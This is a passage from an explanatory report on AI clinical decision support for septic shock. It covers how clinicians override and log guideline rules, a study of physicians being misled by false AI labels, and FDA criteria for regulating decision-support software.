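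These differences are a good reason to keep thresholds out of the training data where possible. A builder can train a model to read records and explain decisions, tasks that new guideline editions rarely affect, and put the thresholds in code or the prompt.

### Who may set a rule aside, and what to record

Until the builder updates a rule, only a clinician can apply the new advice. The doctor treating the 78-year-old therefore needs a quick way to reject a recommendation for norepinephrine. The prescriber responsible for the patient should be able to override a default rule like this one, because the decision can't wait for a committee.

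A prohibition such as the starch ban doesn't need an override inside the system, because it restricts only what the software may recommend. A doctor who wants the product can still order it in the usual way and take responsibility for the decision. Changing the ban should require the agreement of the clinicians who approved it.

An override record should include the version of the rule, the values and times the program used, what the clinician did instead, and why. The reason affects what needs to be fixed. Having clinicians choose it from a short menu would make the records easy to count, and the form should also leave room for a comment.

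| Reason for the override | What to examine |
|---|---|
| The reading was wrong or old | the data connection |
| The patient has a condition that should exempt them | the list of exceptions |
| The patient refused the treatment | whether the program can find refusals in the record |
| The rule doesn't match the guideline | the rule's wording and edition |

Suppose the norepinephrine rule applied to 400 patients in six months, half of them aged 65 or over. Doctors overrode it for 10 of the younger patients and 70 of the older ones, and 60 of those 70 had a MAP of 60 to 64. The overall override rate is 20%, which could be mistaken for ordinary disagreement. But the rate is 5% for younger patients and 35% for older ones, and the blood pressures show that the rule lacks a branch for older patients with a MAP of 60 to 64. The hospital can calculate these rates only if it also records the cases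 where doctors accepted the rule.

A high override rate doesn't prove that a rule is wrong. Doctors may be ignoring good advice, so somebody has to compare a sample of the overrides with the guideline. Comparing patients' outcomes won't show whether the rule is wrong, because doctors may override it mostly for patients who are less ill. A wrong rule can also have a low override rate, because doctors may accept bad recommendations without noticing.

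### Physicians and a false AI label

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians notice that an AI is wrong when they can see the evidence. In two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

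| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating, out of 100 | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians on average treated about ten fewer of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients than of the 30 "high sensitivity" ones. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, the false label led to about five fewer recoveries per physician. In the second experiment, physicians gave a useless drug to more than half of their patients and rated it as moderately effective. The first experiment also measured physicians' general attitudes to AI and how reliable they thought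 this system was, but neither significantly affected how often they gave the drug.

Physicians in the first experiment left only about three "high sensitivity" patients untreated on average, too few to estimate how many would have recovered without treatment. The study also had no comparison group whose labels came from a human expert, so the results don't show that physicians trust an AI's label more than anyone else's. Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the findings to practice, because the task was artificial and the physicians had no medical history to check the label against.

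They tested false labels, not misapplied guideline rules, and a misapplied rule could be easier or harder to catch. A doctor who has read the 2026 edition can reject norepinephrine for the 78-year-old immediately, without learning anything from outcomes. But a doctor who hasn't read it will get misleading feedback, because the patient's MAP will probably rise from 62 to 70 on the drug, which looks like success, while any harm, such as more frequent irregular heart rhythms, might show up only across many patients.

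Clinicians are therefore most likely to catch errors they already know about. A hospital should have someone check the rules against each new edition of the guideline, rather than rely on clinicians to discover that a rule is outdated. That person should also review a sample of accepted recommendations as well as the overrides.

The way the system presents its advice may help doctors avoid following its mistakes. Vinas and colleagues mention designs that ask for the doctor's own opinion before showing the AI's, though they didn't test one. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports in its full title that such warnings reduce people's adoption of an AI's bias. Its participants were 175 university students who classified images of invented tissue samples, so the effect on experienced doctors may differ.

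### What the FDA regulates

US law also distinguishes between software that supports a clinician's judgement and software that directs it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate some decision-support software as a medical device because it falls outside the legal definition of one. FDA's non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) explains the four conditions for this exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, which can include guidelines. It must support a professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement, and the professional must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently.

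Much software that applies guidelines can meet these conditions. The FDA's example is a program that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluid. Treating septic shock is different because it is urgent. In the agency's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth condition because the professional probably won't have time to review its reasoning. A single blood pressure result counts as medical information, but a program that analysed a continuous stream of readings would probably fail the first condition too.

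A commercial version of SepsisAgent would therefore almost certainly be a regulated device, though Wu and colleagues don't offer it for clinical use. *Clinical decision support* (2026), a blog post about the version of the guidance issued earlier in January, likewise concludes that software that detects sepsis from real-time data is still regulated.

FDA used to require this kind of software to list several treatment options, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. Critics said this forced developers to add artificial choices where a guideline supported only one best treatment. Under the current guidance, FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements on software that recommends a single treatment if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This could help a tool that applies a clear rule to a non-urgent decision, but not one that recommends norepinephrine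 in shock. A rule that clinicians couldn't override would also be hard to reconcile with the third condition.

Two of the agency's recommendations for unregulated software would be useful in any system. The software or its labelling should identify the guideline's date or version, and its output should indicate any missing or unexpected data. SepsisAgent's printed prompt doesn't include the edition of its protocols. A note that the vasopressor rule came from the 2021 edition would give the 78-year-old's doctor a reason to check it.

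Regulation of products built on language models is still unsettled. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on evaluating them before sale, monitoring them afterwards and assessing their risks. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, but MedTech Dive points out that it isn't new policy. Under one proposal, manufacturers may need to monitor the general-purpose model underneath their product as well as the product itself, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). If a supplier replaces that model, the new one may follow the same prompt differently, so a hospital would have to repeat its tests even though neither the guideline nor the encoded rule had changed.
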